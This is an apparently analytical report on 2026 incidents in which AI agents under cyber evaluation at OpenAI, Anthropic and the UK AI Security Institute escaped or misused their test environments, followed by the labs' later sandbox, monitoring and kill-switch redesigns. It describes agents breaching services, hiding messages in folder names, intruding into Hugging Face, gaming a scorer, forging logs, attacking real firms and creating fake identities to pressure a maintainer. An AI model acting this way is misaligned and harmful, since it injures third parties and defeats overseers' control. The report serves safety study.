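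On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

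It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring the service, responders found an account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with software that let the agents run their own commands. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. It also stopped giving new jobs the shared credential. The rebuilt service started with no messages, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

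### From the restart to the disclosure

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had deleted the old messages, but it had trained the research model while the first board was in use. Rebuilding a server could not remove anything the model had learned from that experience, because it was stored in the model's weights.

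On 9 July, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, which gave them a computer outside OpenAI's network to work from. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to misuse the software Hugging Face uses to process uploads, and got back secrets from one of the company's servers. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on these servers. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

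Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and locked the agents out on 13 July. The agents' activity had already fallen sharply because a large share of them had stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines.

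Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. OpenAI's later report shows that the agents came fairly close to being able to alter software. On 13 July, one of them changed a private Hugging Face repository and made the company's build system run a command, but the change never became part of a release.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's agents were still working inside its network. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of Artifactory's accounts, and the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters the same day. One agent read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Responders began to shut down ExploitGym.

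On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because of the break-in, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

### An attempt to fool the scorer

OpenAI's announcement described the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR and Redwood found a more unusual motive. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the new message board. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

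Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a calculated flag seem legitimate. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents hoped to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked.

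METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Around 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, while around 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, and OpenAI would have recorded successful attacks that never took place. The break-in did not improve their scores. Even without it, the results of agents that used the board would be a poor measure of what one model can do alone, because those agents had shared their work with hundreds of others.

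The agents also tampered with the evidence. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and METR found such false outputs in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Perhaps OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded the false output. Either way, reviewers need a record of commands from a system the agent cannot tamper with.

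### How far METR and Redwood could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

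OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report marks any redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

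The investigators needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically. METR could not rule out that it had also misled the investigators deliberately. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend heavily on the model's interpretation.

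### The substituted benchmark image

On 9 July, an agent began an attack on the test material. The programs that agents had to attack ran from container images, which Artifactory cached. Agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a closely related benchmark. Any job that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead.

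The agent aimed to have its own target start from the substitute image, which would have let it run commands there and collect the flag. The scorer would then have recorded a successful attack on a program that the agents had supplied. The substitution could also have spoiled other tests that used the same image, even if the agents taking them were honest.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache had worked, but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the image. METR's findings are consistent with this. The agents built easier versions of many targets and apparently got them into the cache, but METR never saw Artifactory deliver one. But METR's evidence ends on 13 July. OpenAI's timeline records a different kind of interference on 19 July, when an agent took over the connection points of a live challenge that other agents were using.

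Requesting images by hash would have prevented this substitution. The agents also didn't need to store anything in Artifactory. A service that gave them read-only access to approved packages and images would have protected the test material and removed an easy place to leave messages.

### How training contributed

OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from its models' training and testing to find out where the behaviour came from. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside the task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs that produced the research model,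 the rate of such probing rose as training went on.

The agents may have picked up the habit of leaving each other messages from legitimate training. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the agents generalised from this to improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the training run, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

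The agents were also too ready to accept each other's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover those servers. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. A desire for a high score doesn't explain this very well, so the training in teamwork may have mattered as much as the rewards for cheating.

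Unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. If n is the number of tasks discussed, the chances that an unsolved task and a solved one came up were

unsolved: 0.93n / 198

solved: 0.07n / 700

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

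Some of the 198 tasks may be possible but very hard. But METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. If they are right, models must have produced correct flags for at least 70 of those tasks by some other method, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them.

It would be better to have experts check the tasks that no model has solved, and to give agents a way to report that a task is impossible and stop, than to remove all of those tasks. Removing them would reduce the incentive to cheat, but they are the tasks most likely to reveal a new model's abilities.

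OpenAI's evidence suggests that the rewards used in training contributed to the attack, but it doesn't prove that different rewards would have prevented it. In Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment, further training on flawed environments led a model to attack a simulated Hugging Face, which makes this explanation more plausible.

### Which failure mattered most?

OpenAI's early statements emphasised a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, but there were several. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with reporting eight. Without these flaws, the agents would have found it much harder to reach the internet. But the first message board did not depend on any such flaw, and agents got around the repairs of 5 and 6 July within two days. Any complicated service is likely to have undiscovered flaws, and these agents were unusually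 good at finding them.

The environment's design therefore seems a more basic problem than any single flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving service accounts few privileges. The table shows how ordinary controls might have limited the damage.

| Boundary | How it failed | What would have helped |
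|---|---|---|
| Between agents | They could leave messages on a service they all used | A separate credential and storage area for each run |
| Between the sandbox and the internet | Artifactory made requests on the agents' behalf | A fixed stock of packages on a server with no internet access |
| Between training and testing | Both used the same package service | Separate services and networks |
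| Between agents and test material | The cache accepted a substitute under a trusted name | Read-only storage, images requested by hash |
| Between one machine and the cluster | Some service accounts had too many permissions | Least privilege for every account |

OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment altogether.

A different model might never have tested these boundaries. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. A few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a separate escape, in which another pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI had described that incident the day before its announcement.

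Instructions also seem to have mattered. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. OpenAI could perhaps have kept an instruction to stay within the test and still learned almost as much about the models' hacking ability. But developers test models partly because they don't yet know how the models will behave, so a test environment has to withstand a model that behaves badly.

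The strongest criticism of OpenAI concerns its response to early warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed to the team that saw forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary says they "should have".

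Information seems to have been lost between teams. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July were unaware of it. The company also says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is probably true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack.

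OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June, but restarting on 7 July was arguably the worse mistake. By then, OpenAI knew that agents in its test had taken over a service on its research network. It closed the route they had used and ran the same kind of test again two days later, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing there. OpenAI would probably have found the message board if it had required every run to stop when an agent left its sandbox, and to restart only after someone outside the research team had reviewed the agents' transcripts.

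## Anthropic's test environment that was open to the internet

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever got online during hacking tests. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test environment was open to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to escape from a sandbox. That same month, models under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people online, in an evaluation where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

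### A prompt that was wrong about the internet

Anthropic runs some of its cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners, who provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. One partner, Irregular, supplied capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a secret string.

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic didn't explain what each company had assumed. In a statement to Axios for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Irregular said only that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated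 Anthropic's openness.

The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret string. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without cyber classifiers.

### What the review found, and who had noticed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by 24 July had identified three incidents in six runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

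Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was online. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. The only defence known to have reacted at the time was PyPI's automatic security system, which removed a malicious package Claude had uploaded.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. One of these runs was a fourth incident, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal use. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

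There was another disclosure a month later, which Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The attempted break-ins also took place during testing.

### How each model responded to a real target

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the fictional company before it found the real one's website. It then downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, and it carried on until the site stopped responding.

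The four runs may also have affected each other. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real site with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other copies of the model had created. Evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent, but these runs shared a target that earlier runs could change.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document that instructed the fictional company's new employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it, much as the torchtriton attacker had done in 2022. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and many email providers required a phone number. The model tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged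 to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it was using was not real. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors.

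The third model was an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it online. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica, and scanned about 9,000 targets. It broke into one company's systems, which it mistook for another contestant's exercise. When it recognised the company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

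Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. But it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and its later experiments showed that the warning was justified. When it reran the research model from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If the chance stayed the same for every further ten actions, the probability that the model would still be attacking after 100 actions would be

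0.945^10 ≈ 57%

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chance would stay the same, but the model's good behaviour in the original run seems to have been partly luck.

The older Opus 4.6 had tried harder to stop. It accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It also used a command that should have ended the task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

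### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and published its account on 4 August.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its staff had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by AISI's account, did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

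The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

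One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. This happened without a shared package service like the one in OpenAI's test. Any website that agents can post to may let one run influence a later one and distort the later run's results.

AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led agents to think that they couldn't solve the task without going outside it. That doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. Out-Law, citing AISI's technical report, says that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped to remove what they left behind. This makes it hard to believe that AISI's case was a publicity stunt to show off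 powerful models, a possibility that, according to Out-Law, some commentators raised about the summer's incidents.

Other testers have begun checking their own records. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At the end of August, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

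### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise, because Claude had been given a hacking task and a false statement about its internet access. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used an open path.

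Isolation would have prevented all of the incidents in Irregular's environment, so the operational failure was real. The outside security experts in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also drew mainly operational lessons. But operational failure is the weakest explanation in the case of Opus 4.7, which recognized that it was attacking a real company, so Anthropic's prompt cannot have misled it about that.

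On 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security, but now also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 explain the change. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of attempts, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It abandoned the original plan only when told outright in a message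 that the server was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated server to attack instead.

AISI's incident is stronger evidence of an alignment problem, because nobody had left the internet on by mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited a summary of the model's earlier work, which the software uses to save space in long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every attempt. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

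Some of the model's arguments were plainly bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. As in Anthropic's simulations, though, the targets were simulated, so a model that said so was right.

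Anthropic's own judgement of the AISI incident was also severe. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company found overreach and dishonesty.

The July explanation therefore understated the models' part in what happened. Closing the connection would have protected the three organisations, but it would not have changed Mythos 5's tendencies, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed anything so serious. Developers who blame harmful behaviour on a faulty environment may fix the environment and release the model unchanged.

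METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's environment independently, and AISI is giving METR transcripts for a separate review. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) notes that this access raises questions about METR's independence.

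METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. Before the evaluations resumed, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it says it also follows. Cyber tests need these rules more than most tests do because they reward models for persistently getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them thousands of times, which makes even rare misbehaviour likely to occur eventually.

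The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the runs in Irregular's environment would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. Testers should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, because a correctly configured sandbox may still have flaws. Anthropic allows internet access for tests that need it if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

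The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the key for that service has to stay outside the sandbox because an agent can read any key stored inside. If the agent leaked the key, someone else might be able to use an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. A program outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to each request.

Testers should confirm that every challenge can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere for a solution. This check would not have been enough in two of the four incidents, where the target became unreachable during the run, so testers also need to monitor the target and give the agent a way to stop. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target offline.

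Every prompt should state the scope of the test by listing the permitted targets, actions and networks. None of the four prompts in Irregular's environment did. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the first three incidents, but a single statement at the start may lose its effect during a run of ten hours or more. In one experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Evaluators may therefore have to repeat the scope during long runs.

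A prompt should phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the factual statement becomes false, and a model that believes it may conclude that any website it reaches must be fake. The instruction still applies when the connection is open.

A monitor that has been given the test's scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the model runs, and should alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of scope. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but its general security monitoring didn't raise the alert until 28 July. Anthropic found its January incident seven months after it happened. AISI (2026) now also says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

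A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Testers could use two monitors, one that reads the model's reasoning and one that sees only the model's actions.

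## How OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt their environments

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing while they added barriers around their sandboxes and began to monitor more of what their models did. OpenAI described its new design in a series of reports between August and November, and one of its models got online again during that period.

### OpenAI's first repairs

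Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then decided job by job which work could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out the new requirements. By then OpenAI had a second reason to hurry, because on 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

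**Virtual machines.** OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code. On Linux, it puts each container inside a small virtual machine, according to APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). The container limits which files and processes a program can reach. The virtual machine has its own operating system, so a model that escapes the container still does not control the physical server.

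The same requirement covers software that processes a model's output, because a model could attack that software through the files it produces. For example, if a grader that opens spreadsheets has a security flaw, a model could create a spreadsheet that exploits it.

**Two network barriers.** Another requirement is that breaking into one job or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. This takes at least two independent barriers. The sandbox is the inner barrier. The outer barrier is outside the server and protects against a model that has already taken over the server. It consists of firewalls and cloud network rules, which limit where the server can connect, and account permissions, which limit which cloud services it can use.

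OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Agents now have fewer places to leave each other messages, as they had done on Artifactory, and one compromised service endangers fewer jobs. Agents that are supposed to work together can still share particular files and services. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them, so stolen credentials are less useful.

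**Wider monitoring.** OpenAI's monitors did not run on the July evaluations. They must now cover all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. A detector inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Running the investigators only on suspicious cases saves computing power.

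OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible change from June, when responders let the test continue.

### The September failure

These repairs failed about a month after they became public. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that on 20 September a model in training reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, a machine that looks up website addresses. The model's access was limited, but it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and did not resume until 1 October.

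A wrong setting is more ordinary than the unknown flaws that agents exploited in July, and in some ways more worrying. OpenAI had said that no single compromised service should open a route to the internet, but one badly configured server apparently did. The reason is unclear from the published accounts. OpenAI may not yet have moved this run to the new environment, or both barriers may have let DNS traffic through.

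OpenAI did respond much better than it had in June, because this time it stopped.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. Such documentation could have helped in September if it had required someone to list every service the run could reach and show how each was configured.

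### A stored copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced that models in frontier RL training no longer use the live internet. Instead, they search and browse web pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed in advance.

This mainly protects other people's websites, because a model that has only a saved copy of a site can't break into it or post on it. It also helps protect the integrity of training. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents left messages on GitHub that later agents found, and a read-only store would prevent that. A lab can also search a fixed collection of pages for test answers or poisoned text before a run starts. It has to do that search, because a leaked answer in the stored copy is as useful to a cheating model as one on the live web.

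Using a stored copy of the web can make a task impossible if the task needs a page that isn't in the copy. The Google Drive task that set off the events at OpenAI in May was impossible for a similar reason. A lab that takes its training offline therefore has to check that each task is still possible, or it may give its models more reasons to try to escape the environment.

OpenAI's training systems still have some outside connections, which they need for logs, performance measurements and identity checks. Each connection is a possible route out, so the firewalls and permissions around the servers are still necessary.

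### A central stop

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a system that tracks research jobs that use a model, from RL training to data processing, and can stop them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it stops them. When a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

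The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a temporary copy of the records, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests from the jobs it covers until the system is working again, so an agent can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

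The 35 seconds may be a small part of the total delay. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff need another 30 to decide, the model has an hour to act. That would still have been quick enough to stop the agents at Hugging Face, which needed almost 13 hours to take over several clusters. For some problems, OpenAI no longer waits for a person to decide. For example, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

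Cutting off a model's output prevents it from making new decisions, but does not by itself stop a program the model has left running elsewhere. In July, responders would still have had to find the application agents had taken over at Modal and ask Modal or its customer to clean it up.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes these measures as part of a longer process. Models stay in sandboxes during research, when they may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its own staff use them, before releasing them to customers.

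### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic had started strengthening its security in early April, before the July incidents. Its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls could not handle.

The project made several changes that resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic set its compute clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so if an engineer forgets to configure a job's network access, the job is cut off instead of exposed. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

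Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a program that gets onto the network could pose as a trusted service, for example to request a checkpoint or send false results to a grader. Anthropic also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which might catch a setting that would open a connection by mistake.

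Anthropic acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

After the incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to sandboxes with stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to escape so that it could fix any weaknesses they found. It also built a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

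Blocking an action in advance is better than stopping a job afterwards if the classifier is accurate. In a hacking test, though, the model is supposed to probe machines, so the classifier has to distinguish probes of the target from probes of the sandbox around it. A false alarm could end a legitimate attempt and make the model look less capable than it is.

Using the classifier in RL could also teach a model to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how.

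The two companies began by taking different activities offline. OpenAI's October announcement concerned training, while Kitson reported that Anthropic had recently turned off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's post of 31 August does not describe anything like Control Room, although Anthropic's classifier can stop individual tasks.

### Three layers that may be only one

Suppose that an environment has three layers of defence: a sandbox, an outer firewall and a monitor that can stop the job. Each fails in 1% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

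0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose all three layers get their settings from the same configuration service and fail only when it does. When it fails, the sandbox opens, the firewall lets the traffic through and the monitor switches off. The chance of a complete failure is then 1%, 10,000 times higher. A tester who examined each layer separately would measure the same 1% failure rate in both environments.

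Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if only some of each layer's failures come from the shared service and the rest are independent.

| Share of failures that come from the shared service | Complete failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | about 100 |
| 10% | about 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

Even a small dependency between the layers removes most of the benefit of having three. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same configuration service would hardly help.

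The way to find such a dependency is to make one layer fail on purpose and see whether the next one still works. In general,

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, if A has failed) × P(C fails, if A and B have failed)

Each of these three probabilities is 1% if the layers are independent, but the last two are 100% if the layers depend entirely on a shared service. In that case, a tester who switches off the sandbox will quickly find that the firewall is off too.

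Testing each layer separately also takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole system at once. If a layer failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing all three layers this way takes about 900 attempts. Reaching the same confidence in a one-in-a-million failure rate by attacking the complete system would take about three million attempts without a failure.

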